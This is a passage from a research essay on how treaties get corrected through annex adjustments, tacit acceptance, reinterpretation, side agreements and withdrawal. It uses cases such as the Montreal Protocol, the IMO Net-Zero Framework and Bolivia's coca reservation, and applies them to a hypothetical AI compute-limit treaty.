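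*Treaty rigidity and domestic democracy* (Jakob Hohnerlein, 2022) discusses the United Nations conventions of 1961 and 1988, which require their parties to prohibit the recreational use of cannabis and other drugs. Support for a more liberal policy has since grown in many countries, but governments that favoured one did not propose amendments at UN meetings on the conventions. A majority can change the lists of controlled substances, but this would not end the controls on cannabis, because the main text of the 1961 convention also regulates it by name. Uruguay in 2013 and Canada in 2018 passed laws to create legal cannabis markets, in open breach of the conventions.

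A country's constitution determines whether a statute that conflicts with a treaty takes effect in domestic law. In Canada, Britain and the United States, a later statute takes effect even if it violates a treaty. Germany's constitutional court confirmed in 2015 that the German parliament has the same power. In the Netherlands, courts usually refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a treaty. A Dutch parliament that wanted to lift a mistaken treaty limit would therefore have to wait for the treaty to be amended, change the constitution or see the country leave the treaty.

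Even if the new law is valid at home, the other parties may retaliate or seek compensation, and other governments may trust the country's promises less. Uruguay and Canada accepted these risks for a policy with strong domestic support. A government would probably be less willing to take them for a technical correction that few voters have heard of.

National laws also create a timing problem when the parties do agree on a correction. Suppose governments adopt an amendment in 2030 that raises the compute limit, the amendment enters into force in 2034, and a national parliament needs two years to pass the matching statute. If the parliament applies the higher limit in 2032, its country is in breach of the treaty for two years. If it starts work only in 2034, the old limit lasts until 2036. It can avoid both problems by passing the statute early and having it take effect on the same day as the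 amendment, but legislators then have to find time for a law that may never apply.

### When a country may bind its future parliaments

Parliaments usually approve treaties before governments ratify them, but Hohnerlein argues that this past approval is not enough to justify these constraints. In a democracy, today's minority must have a fair chance to become the majority and change the law, and a treaty that governments can amend only unanimously takes away much of that chance.

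Hohnerlein accepts two kinds of justification. The first is that a treaty serves a constitutional purpose, such as protecting human rights or stopping one country from undermining another's democratic choices. The second is that countries face a shared problem they cannot solve separately, such as pollution that crosses borders or governments weakening their standards to compete for business. He objects to treaties that merely protect a domestic policy from the next government.

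By this standard, the drug conventions go too far, because they require countries to criminalise growing cannabis even for personal use, whether or not it affects anyone abroad. Hohnerlein contrasts them with the 2000 convention on organised crime, where the offences that countries must create concern cross-border crime. A treaty limit on training compute could meet the standard if a dangerous model trained in one country could cause harm in others. A treaty that also dictated how each country's hospitals could use small, harmless models would be harder to justify.

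Hohnerlein also wants treaties to include a way to leave or a realistic way to amend them. He cites a Bavarian court's ruling on a gambling agreement among Germany's 16 states. The court held that a state must normally be able to leave after the length of one parliamentary term, so that a newly elected parliament can eventually choose a different policy. Hohnerlein would allow a longer commitment if the treaty is easier to amend. Drafters who want to bind the parties to a compute limit for fifteen years would therefore have a stronger case if a majority could correct the limit during that time.

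The test is easy to pass, since most policies have some effect abroad. Hohnerlein thinks judges should defer to politicians and intervene only when a treaty has no plausible connection to an international concern. His conditions would also weaken each country's promise to the others, because any of them could leave every four or five years. His argument is therefore more useful as advice to drafters than as a way for courts to remove errors from treaties already in force.

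### Firms and campaign groups

Companies also adapt to a treaty. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes a theory, developed by the political scientist Paul Pierson and others, that rules become harder to abandon as people invest in ways that depend on them. The earlier example of tankers with separate ballast tanks shows why a government might want to protect such investments. The companies may have a different reason to defend the rule.

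Investments made under a treaty rule can create opposition to both loosening and tightening it. Suppose an AI company has spent $100 million on equipment that lets inspectors verify the size of its training runs. If every new competitor must spend the same amount, the rule protects the company from competition. That protection, rather than the money already spent, gives the company a financial reason to defend the rule. The firms that make the equipment would also want to keep the rule, because they would lose customers without it. If governments wanted to lower the compute limit instead, the resistance would come from companies whose largest data centres would lose value.

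Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted organisations rather than company spending, so her figures do not test this theory. The theory also leaves out the companies that a faulty rule harms. If the compute limit blocks profitable medical models, their developers have a reason to lobby for a higher limit, and they may do so in several countries at once.

Campaign groups can also either defend a treaty's rules or push to change them. The Center for Gender and Refugee Studies defends the existing text of the Refugee Convention, while environmental groups helped build support for the 1982 ban on commercial whaling. Laurens and colleagues found that governments amended treaties less than half as often as usual when the treaties gave outsiders a formal role. This might mean that outside groups defend existing rules, but the result disappeared when the researchers removed the extreme cases. They suggest instead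 that governments may ignore outside advice, or that these arrangements may be badly designed or never put into practice.

National rules create the same interests, since companies invest to comply with statutes and agency staff defend their programmes much as international officials do. The main difference is how many governments the defenders of a rule have to win over. In a national legislature, both sides compete for the same majority. If a treaty with sixty parties requires unanimity, an industry can keep the old rule by persuading a single government. Even if it had only a 2% chance with each government, independently of the others, it would have a 70% chance of persuading at least one. If three-quarters of the parties could adopt an amendment that bound everyone, the industry would need sixteen governments to block it.

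Foreign investors can sometimes also use the investment treaties described earlier to claim compensation when a government changes its rules. Philip Morris, for example, brought claims against Uruguay and Australia over their tobacco laws and lost both. Spain promised solar investors a fixed price for 20 years and later cut it sharply. In 2017, an arbitration tribunal accepted that Spain could change its law but held that the investors could not have expected so drastic a change. A review committee later annulled the award on procedural grounds. Hohnerlein notes that newer investment treaties give governments more freedom, and that tribunals increasingly reject the idea that investors can expect the law to stay the same. But where such claims remain possible, a country could also face them for changing its law to match an amended treaty.

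Governments can reduce opposition to a national or international rule change by exempting existing equipment or phasing in the change. The 1973 ballast-tank rule covered only new tankers, so owners did not have to rebuild their existing ships. However, the problem then takes longer to correct. If a tanker lasts 25 years, some ships of the old design may still be at sea 25 years after the new rule takes effect.

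## Annexes, adjustments and tacit acceptance

If drafters expect a rule to go out of date, they can write the treaty so that the rule is quicker to change. They usually put figures, lists and technical standards in an annex that the parties can change without another round of ratification. A government that ratifies such a treaty consents to changes it has not yet seen, so drafters normally add safeguards for states that might lose a vote.

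The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the shipping conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Chemical Weapons Convention all have procedures of this kind. Each can turn a formal proposal into a binding rule within about two years. But governments still have to agree on the change, and they have so far failed to agree on the IMO's plan to cut greenhouse gases from ships.

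### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

When governments wrote the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists were still working out how much damage each chemical did to the ozone layer, so the drafters let the parties "adjust" the size and timing of the required cuts in production and consumption.

Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. A party can then propose an adjustment, which the secretariat must send to every other party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties have to try for consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The depositary then notifies the parties, and six months later the adjustment normally binds all of them, including any that voted against it. Parties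 don't have to ratify the adjustment and can't opt out of it, although a party can withdraw from the protocol at a year's notice.

Governments used this procedure at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Each set of adjustments entered into force between seven and ten months after adoption. The original treaty would only have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990, the parties decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

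At the 1990 meeting in London, governments adopted an adjustment and an amendment to the Montreal Protocol at the same time, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two procedures. The adjustment needed no ratification and bound every party after eight months. The amendment, which added new chemicals and created the fund for developing countries, needed 20 ratifications. It entered into force after 25 months, and only for the countries that had ratified it. The amendment also required more of governments, so the procedure may not account for the whole difference.

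The parties have also used the procedure to relax a rule. In 2007, they sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products. From 2020, industrialised countries could use only small amounts, to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The exemption didn't cover existing fire-suppression equipment or a few specialised uses, such as solvents for making rocket engines. The parties added these in November 2018, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2019, six months before the ban began. If the change had bound only the countries that ratified it, some of those countries might still have been bound to follow the stricter rule towards countries that hadn't, as in the earlier example of the compute limit.

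The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, without needing the two-thirds vote. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, since a government that expects to lose has reason to bargain for an exemption instead of refusing to agree. But most governments also wanted to protect the ozone layer, companies were developing substitutes, and the fund paid many of the costs of developing countries. The protocol's record therefore does not show how well the procedure would work among governments that disagreed about the goal.

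Countries still have to put an adjustment into national law. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out schedule whenever the parties speed up the protocol's, so the agency has to issue a new rule but Congress does not have to pass a new statute.

### Silence as consent at the IMO

Shipping rules once needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force. For the conventions of the 1970s, governments therefore switched to tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent.

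The 1973 convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, is typical. Its Annex VI deals with air pollution and has 108 parties, which between them register more than 97% of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. A proposed change to the annex goes through these steps:

- The IMO circulates the text at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
- Two-thirds of the annex's parties present and voting must adopt it. Abstentions do not count.
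- The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of world tonnage.
- If neither happens, the amendment enters into force six months later for every party except those that objected.

The IMO sets out these voting rules in its guide to the Net-Zero Framework, the climate plan for shipping. Under them, an amendment takes at least 16 months to enter into force after adoption, or 22 months after circulation. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, says in its article *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that tacit acceptance has been the norm for 50 years. Shipowners value the procedure because it gives them a definite date for each new rule. The 58 amendments to the 1974 safety convention suggest that such changes have become routine.

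If a party objects to a MARPOL amendment, its ships may still have to comply when they call at ports in countries that accepted the change. The objecting party counts as a non-party for that amendment, and parties must not treat ships from non-parties more favourably than other ships. This limits the benefit of opting out and gives a strongly opposed government a reason to prevent adoption altogether.

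### Updating the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its three "schedules" list the chemicals that parties must declare and open to inspection. The main text is very hard to amend because a single negative vote blocks an amendment, and every party that votes for it must then ratify it. The schedules have a simpler procedure, which also covers administrative and technical changes to most other parts of the annexes.

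A party sends its proposal to the head of the organisation that runs the treaty, who has 60 days to assess its consequences. The Executive Council, made up of 41 parties, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council supports the change and no party objects in the next 90 days, the change passes without a meeting of all the parties. If any party objects, the annual conference decides, and two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change if consensus fails. The change normally binds every party 180 days after they receive notice of its approval, so an uncontested proposal takes about a year.

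Governments have seldom used this procedure. A change that took effect in 1999 relaxed a rule requiring 30 days' notice before any transfer of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, because the rule hampered shipments of tiny amounts for medical diagnosis. Another, in 2005, let countries that joined the treaty late convert old weapons factories to peaceful use.

The schedules themselves stayed the same for 22 years. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the schedules did not list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals that October, and Russia proposed its own additions. The council backed the first proposal in January 2019, but a member state objected, so it went to the conference. The conference adopted both sets of changes by consensus in November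 2019, and they entered into force in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

Correcting the schedules took much longer than 20 months. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, revealed its existence in 1992 and published the structures of several Novichoks in 2008. Even counting only from 2008, the gap in the schedules lasted nearly 12 years. For the first ten, no government made the formal proposal needed to start the quick procedure, partly because listing the chemicals would draw attention to how they are made.

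The gap also did limited damage, because the main text already prohibited using a Novichok as a weapon. Adding the chemicals to the schedules strengthened declarations and inspections without changing what the parties had promised each other.

| | Montreal Protocol adjustment | MARPOL annex, tacit acceptance | Chemical Weapons Convention annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a change passes | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority of both developing and other countries | Two-thirds of parties voting | No objection to the council's recommendation, or a decision by the conference |
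| What can stop it after adoption | Nothing | Objections from a third of parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | Nothing |
| Who is bound | Every party | Every party that does not object | Every party |
| Adoption to entry into force | 7 to 10 months | At least 16 months | About 6 months for the 2019 changes |
| Use | Seven meetings, 1990 to 2018 | Routine since the 1970s | Three occasions by 2020 |

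### The Net-Zero Framework

In 2023, the IMO's members agreed to aim for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. Their plan for getting there, the Net-Zero Framework, would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce more than 85% of the industry's emissions. Each ship would have to keep its fuel's greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy below limits that tightened every year. A ship that exceeded them could buy credits from cleaner ships or pay into an IMO fund. The proposed charge for missing the easier of two targets was $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026).

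Governments wrote the framework as an amendment to Annex VI, so it could enter into force by tacit acceptance. BIMCO points out that MARPOL amendments are usually small and uncontroversial, but this one required expensive fuels that were not readily available and would raise very large sums. Several governments thought a fund went beyond the scope of the convention, but the IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could include one if they chose.

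The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States was absent. Approval only allowed the text to be circulated, and the parties still had to adopt it at an extraordinary session in October. Meanwhile, the United States threatened supporters of the plan with trade measures and other retaliation, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond recounts in *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*.

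The April result was well above two-thirds, but defections have a large effect under a two-thirds rule because supporters need at least two votes for every vote against. If a supporting country abstains, the yes side loses one vote. If that country votes no, the yes side loses one vote and needs two more to offset the vote against. Had the same countries voted again in October, eleven switches from yes to no would have been enough to defeat the framework, by turning 63 to 16 into 52 to 27.

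On the last day of the October session, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, so no vote on adoption took place. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025), a report by an engine industry association, lists several governments that had changed position since April. China and India voted to postpone, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

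The voting rules made postponing the framework much easier than adopting it. Adoption needed two-thirds of the votes cast by parties to Annex VI, while adjournment needed a simple majority of the votes cast by IMO members, whether or not they were parties to the annex. At least 19 of the 127 delegations that voted or abstained on adjournment could not have voted on the framework itself, because the annex had 108 parties.

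Some of the 57 governments that voted to adjourn may only have wanted more time, so the vote does not show how many opposed the plan. If all 57 had been entitled to vote on adoption and had voted no, supporters would have needed 114 votes, which is more than the number of parties to the annex.

Supporters also had reason to fear a narrow win. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* explains that states with more than half of registered tonnage could have overturned the result by objecting in writing. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands account for over 40% of world tonnage, so those three and one or two other large registries could have blocked an amendment that two-thirds of the parties had adopted. Any 36 parties, regardless of size, could also have blocked it.

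### The attempt to require explicit acceptance

Opponents could also slow the framework down by making its entry into force depend on explicit acceptance. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed this, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Under MARPOL, the body that adopts a change to an annex can decide at the time of adoption that the parties must accept it explicitly.

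Under tacit acceptance, the framework would have entered into force unless 36 of the 108 parties, or parties with half of world tonnage, objected. Explicit acceptance would have required 72 parties, with at least half of that tonnage between them, to accept the framework formally, so a government that was indifferent, distracted or worried about American retaliation could have helped to block it by doing nothing.

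Under the waiting-time model used earlier, if parties took an average of three years each to accept, 72 of the 108 would have accepted after about 3.3 years, compared with ten months under the tacit procedure. The real wait would probably have been longer, since some parties were unlikely ever to accept this amendment.

Explicit acceptance would also have caused a drafting problem. The framework's first monitoring year was due to start on 1 January 2028. BIMCO warned that if acceptances came in slowly, the amendment might enter into force after the start dates of some requirements, which could make those requirements retroactive.

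Many governments supported the proposal, but others insisted on the usual procedure. The group drafting the final text included both options, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, Liberia's ship registry. The committee adjourned before reviewing that text, so it did not choose between them. BIMCO stressed that the lack of a decision set no precedent, and wanted any revised framework to keep tacit acceptance.

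### The second postponement

The dispute had also delayed several minor changes to Annex VI in the same package, including tighter pollution limits for ships in the north-east Atlantic and new tests for certain engines. The IMO circulated these changes separately a week after the October session, and the committee adopted them in spring 2026. They will enter into force on 1 September 2027 unless enough parties object, according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026). Tacit acceptance was therefore still working normally for ordinary amendments while the Net-Zero Framework was stalled.

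Nearly 100 delegations gave their views on the framework at the same spring meeting, and the committee planned to resume the extraordinary session on 4 December 2026. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) quotes Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez as saying members had to "rebuild trust".

A working group in late November could not agree on a text. Researchers at University College London found that most of the governments that spoke still supported the design approved in April 2025, as reported in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). A minority, mainly oil producers, wanted a single set of targets instead of two. Several delegations also argued again that mandatory payments had no place in Annex VI.

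The extraordinary session never resumed. The committee's regular meeting began on 30 November and took over the Friday reserved for the extraordinary session. This ruled out adoption that week, because the IMO had circulated the framework for adoption only at the extraordinary session, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) explains.

On 4 December, the committee instead approved an outline for a new legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the changes. The two sets of targets would start as one and split later, at a date the outline does not set. The targets are open to negotiation again. Instead of paying into the fund, companies could comply by investing in projects to cut shipping emissions, and might earn a return. The Pacific island state of Tonga objected that the outline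 merely put off the main disputes until the next session.

Negotiations on the new text start in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 1 January 2030. If governments approve a text in April 2027, under MARPOL they must circulate it for six months before adopting it and then wait at least another 16 months, so it could enter into force in early 2029 at the earliest. Schuler (2026) notes in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that the original framework technically remains available, but Dominguez said the April talks would concentrate on the new text.

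Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that Dominguez also said the committee had not forced a vote because a divisive decision could make it harder to agree on the guidelines, checks and certificates that the rules would need. This is a serious concern, because governments enforce IMO rules on the ships they register and in their own ports. A government that had lost the vote could delay the guidelines or enforce the rules half-heartedly.

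But supporters may also have lacked the votes. A majority of the governments that speak in a working group can easily fall short of two-thirds of the parties voting. Because no vote has tested the level of support, it is impossible to say how much of the delay came from a preference for consensus and how much from a shortage of votes. Waiting for consensus has drawbacks either way. The World Resources Institute warned in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that countries could weaken the plan in negotiations, and that shipowners meanwhile keep ordering vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades.

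### Why the core bargain stays out of reach

Tacit acceptance and similar procedures mainly shorten the time between adoption and entry into force. They do little to shorten the time a government takes to make a proposal or the others take to agree to it. Most of the delay to the chemical schedules came before the proposal, and all of the delay to the Net-Zero Framework so far has come before adoption.

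Drafters also limit what the easy procedure can change. The Montreal Protocol's parties can adjust the cuts for chemicals already on its lists, but adding a new group of chemicals, as the Kigali Amendment did, takes an amendment that each country must ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes from its simplified procedure the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand at another's facilities at short notice. These rules are among the most intrusive obligations in the treaty, and the exclusion means governments don't have to worry that others will rewrite them that way.

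The line between a technical detail and the core bargain is not always clear. A limit on training compute is a single number and would fit easily in an annex, but changing it could decide which countries' companies may build the most capable models. Members of the whaling convention passed the 1982 ban described earlier by changing the catch limits in a schedule, which takes three-quarters of the votes.

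Such cases give governments reason to keep important figures out of annexes, or to insist on safeguards such as the Montreal Protocol's double majority or MARPOL's right to object. These safeguards make governments more willing to accept the procedure, but they also give opponents of a particular change a way to delay, weaken or avoid it.

National parliaments also lose some control. They approve the treaty once and may have no vote on later changes to its annexes, even important ones. This strengthens Hohnerlein's concern about treaties that bind future majorities, although he would also consider a realistic way of amending a treaty to be a point in its favour.

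A procedure that speeds up corrections can also speed up mistakes. At the spring 2026 meeting, the IMO's committee was about to give governments access to fuel consumption data for individual ships. Russia wanted each country to be able to withhold the data for its own ships, and the committee added a clause allowing this. The United States complained that governments had considered the new wording without the required advance notice. Cyprus and Germany argued that a country that withheld its own data should not be able to see everyone else's, and asked for guidelines on this. The committee adopted the clause at the same meeting.

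If such a clause turned out to be a serious mistake, the parties could stop it only by objecting in large numbers within ten months. A correcting amendment would have to circulate for six months before adoption and would take effect 16 months after it. Even if a government proposed the amendment on the day the committee adopted the clause, the clause would be in force for at least six months before the correction replaced it. The notice periods make these procedures slower than an agency rule, but they also give governments time to find mistakes, provided that governments don't rewrite the text on the last day.

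## Reinterpretation, side agreements and withdrawal

A government that cannot get a faulty rule amended can try to reinterpret it, make a separate agreement with other willing parties, or withdraw from the treaty. These routes can be much faster than amendment, but most of them help only some of the parties and do not change the text.

### New readings of an old text

Article 31(3) of the United Nations' Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider any later agreement between the parties about what it means, and any later practice that shows they agree on its meaning. The parties don't have to ratify a new reading. The International Law Commission (2018) concluded that they can record it in a non-binding memorandum or a decision of their regular conference, and that a party's silence can sometimes help to show agreement.

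The UN Security Council changed its rule on abstentions this way. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter sets a minimum number of votes for any substantive decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). Read literally, this lets a permanent member block a decision by abstaining. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, write that the future permanent members gave the impression in 1945 that they read it this way too.

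In April 1946, the Soviet delegate abstained on a resolution on Spain because, he said, his vote against it would prevent its adoption. The Council treated the resolution as adopted. Dozens of similar abstentions followed. In 1947, the Council's president described this treatment of abstentions as settled practice, and no member disagreed. The International Court of Justice endorsed the practice in 1971. Two years later, the Council adopted a resolution that no permanent member had voted for. Four abstained and China did not take part.

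Amending the Charter would have required ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Governments did amend Article 27 in the 1960s, when they enlarged the Council, but left the phrase about concurring votes unchanged. The new reading, under which a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, probably succeeded because every permanent member gained from it. They could let a resolution pass without endorsing it and still keep their vetoes. The Council also applies the rule itself, so no country had to change its own law.

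A number leaves much less room for interpretation than a phrase like "concurring votes". The parties to an AI treaty could not plausibly read a limit of 10²⁵ operations as 10²⁶. They might agree not to count the computation used to adapt a finished model to medical work. That would help some developers, but not those who need a larger model from the start.

The Commission also presumes that when parties agree on how to read a treaty, they intend to interpret it, not amend it. It found no general agreement that practice alone can amend a treaty. A practice that only some parties follow carries less weight than one that all parties accept.

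Parties may also tolerate a departure from a rule without agreeing that the rule has changed. The 1864 Geneva Convention made a red cross on a white ground the protective sign for military hospitals and ambulances. During its war with Russia in 1877–1878, the Ottoman Empire used a red crescent instead, explaining that the cross offended Muslim soldiers. The other parties accepted this for that war only. Conferences between 1899 and 1907 refused to add the crescent to the treaty, although the Ottoman Empire secured an exception for itself in 1906. A new Geneva Convention recognised the red crescent in 1929, about fifty years after the other parties first tolerated it.

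Even a widely accepted practice can leave the corrected rule unclear. The 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war requires governments to send prisoners home when the fighting ends, but some prisoners are afraid to return. Whenever the Red Cross has acted as intermediary since then, governments have let it ask each prisoner in private whether he wants to go. According to Britain's military manual, this practice implies that governments should not return prisoners against their will. The Commission concludes only that the duty to return them is not absolute.

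### Separate agreements and replacement treaties

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention lets some of the parties change a treaty among themselves if they notify the others. The restrictions described earlier rule this out for a shared compute limit, but such side agreements can work when a rule mainly concerns dealings between pairs of countries.

World Trade Organization members appoint the judges of its appeals body by consensus, so the United States was able to block new appointments. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. In 2020, the European Union, China and several other members made a side agreement to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. This gave them a working appeals system, but it does not cover disputes with the United States, which has not joined.

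The parties to the London Protocol found a similar way around their stalled amendment on exporting carbon dioxide. In 2019, ten years after adopting the amendment, they agreed that willing countries could apply it provisionally before it entered into force. An exporting and an importing country could then go ahead by filing declarations and making an agreement with each other. This let countries that wanted the trade proceed long before the amendment could bind everyone.

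Governments can also write a new treaty and abandon the old one. The United States and the European Communities did this in the 1990s with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade treaty of 1947. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes how they withdrew from GATT, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). Countries had to accept the WTO's rules as a single package, which favoured American and European interests. Developing countries that refused would have lost the old treaty's guarantees of access to the two largest markets.

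A government with less to offer finds it harder to replace a treaty. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and set up a separate organisation with other pro-whaling states, but rejoined the convention ten years later.

Some treaties make replacement more orderly. When a country ratifies certain newer labour or shipping conventions, it either leaves the older convention on the same subject automatically or is required to withdraw from it. Countries still ratify at different times, so the faulty treaty and its replacement can both remain in force for years.

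### The rules on leaving

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a party leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A party withdrawing on either of those grounds must give at least 12 months' notice.

In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee found that the omission was deliberate and that North Korea could not leave (Helfer, 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). The UN Secretary-General thought it could leave only if every other party consented. In 2000, North Korea submitted an overdue report under the treaty, apparently accepting that it was still bound.

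Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. An outdated compute limit in an AI treaty would probably not meet these conditions, since its drafters would foresee that the technology would change. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, note that legal scholars disagree about whether the doctrine is valid and applicable in practice.

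Most governments that leave a treaty rely on an exit clause. Koremenos and Nau (2010, *Exit, No Exit*) found one in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements, most of them bilateral. Nearly all the human rights agreements had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The usual notice period is six or twelve months. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and Nau analysed required at least four months (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

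| Treaty | Earliest exit | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Any time | 3 months | The party must cite extraordinary events |
| Anti-personnel mine ban (1997) | Any time | 6 months | The party must explain its reasons, and stays bound during a war |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Any time | 12 months | The party must cite extraordinary events, and stays bound during a war |
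| Paris Agreement (2015) | Three years after it takes effect | 12 months | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | End of 1936 | 2 years | One party's exit ends the treaty for all |

The delay before a withdrawal takes effect can outlast the government that wants to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after he lost the election. His successor rejoined, and the country was out for 107 days, according to Huikuri (2023). When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the three-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal had expired, and the second exit took effect a year later.

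A party normally has to leave the whole treaty, even if it objects to only one clause. It must keep obeying the treaty until the notice period ends, and it remains responsible for earlier breaches. Many investment treaties also protect existing foreign investments for 10 to 20 years after withdrawal takes effect. A government that leaves one because the protection is too generous may have to wait two decades for the full benefit of leaving.

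### Leaving to change one rule

Some governments give notice of withdrawal to put pressure on the other parties. The 1929 Warsaw Convention capped the compensation an airline owed for a passenger's death at about $8,300. The United States considered this far too low, and in 1965 it gave notice that it would leave. Airlines then agreed to a limit of $75,000 for flights to, from or through the country, and the United States took back its notice just before it was due to take effect. The treaty's own limit did not change, so passengers on other routes gained nothing. The threat worked because international airlines depended heavily on the American market.

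Wu (2024) argues that governments use the same tactic with bilateral investment treaties, and that a government ending one after a rise in lawsuits often wants leverage to renegotiate it. New negotiations sometimes accompany or follow an exit, which fits this argument.

Bolivia used withdrawal to change a single treaty obligation. The 1961 convention on narcotic drugs required its parties to abolish the chewing of coca leaf within 25 years of its entry into force. Chewing coca is an old custom in the Andes, and Bolivia's 2009 constitution protects the plant as part of the country's heritage. That year, Bolivia proposed deleting the requirement, but the United States and several other countries objected.

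Bolivia then sought a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes or modifies an obligation for itself. States can normally make one only when they join a treaty, so Bolivia had to leave first. It gave notice in June 2011, left on 1 January 2012 and asked to rejoin with a reservation allowing traditional uses of coca on its territory. Objections from a third of the parties, or about 62 countries, would have blocked the reservation. Only 15 objected, and Bolivia became a party again in February 2013.

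Bolivia succeeded partly because a reservation was harder to block than an amendment. A small group of objectors had stalled its proposed amendment, but they were far too few to stop it from rejoining with a reservation. The process took about four years and, unlike Uruguay's and Canada's cannabis laws, did not breach the convention. But it changed the rule only for Bolivia, so any other country that wants the same exception would have to leave and rejoin too.

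Leaving a treaty and rejoining with a reservation can fail. In 1998, Trinidad and Tobago left a protocol that lets people complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, then immediately rejoined with a reservation excluding prisoners under sentence of death. The committee rejected the reservation, and the country left again in 2000.

### Leaving for good

In June 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. They wanted to be able to defend their borders with mines because Russia, their neighbour, had never joined the convention and had invaded Ukraine. The convention prohibits reservations, so they could not leave and rejoin with one, as Bolivia had. Their withdrawals took effect that December, and Finland's and Poland's followed early in 2026.

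Withdrawal freed the five countries from the convention's rules on producing, stockpiling and trading mines as well as from the ban on using them. More than 150 other parties are still bound by the original text. If the ban was a mistake for countries that border a hostile power, the withdrawals did not correct it for any other parties in that position. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while it was at war, so it announced that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for.

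Each exit can also reduce what the remaining parties get from a treaty. Suppose five countries have joined an AI treaty with a compute limit that is too low. Each gains 3 from every other party's restraint and loses 8 by obeying the limit, so the treaty is worth 12 − 8 = 4 to each. Suppose also that each stays only while the treaty leaves it better off than no treaty would.

If one country leaves, the treaty is worth 9 − 8 = 1 to each of the other four. If a second leaves, it is worth 6 − 8 = −2 to each of the remaining three, so they leave too, and all five lose the restraint they valued along with the faulty limit. Raising the limit instead might have cut the loss from 8 to 5 and made the treaty worth 7 to each of the five.

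The five countries that signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of their battle fleets, expected this problem and agreed that the whole treaty would end if any one of them withdrew. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed for all five at the end of 1936.

### Treaties that nobody fought over

Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that governments are more likely to abandon treaties that everyone supported at the start than treaties that were contested. If a treaty passes without a political fight, no interest group has had to organise in its favour, and there may be nobody to defend it when it becomes unpopular.

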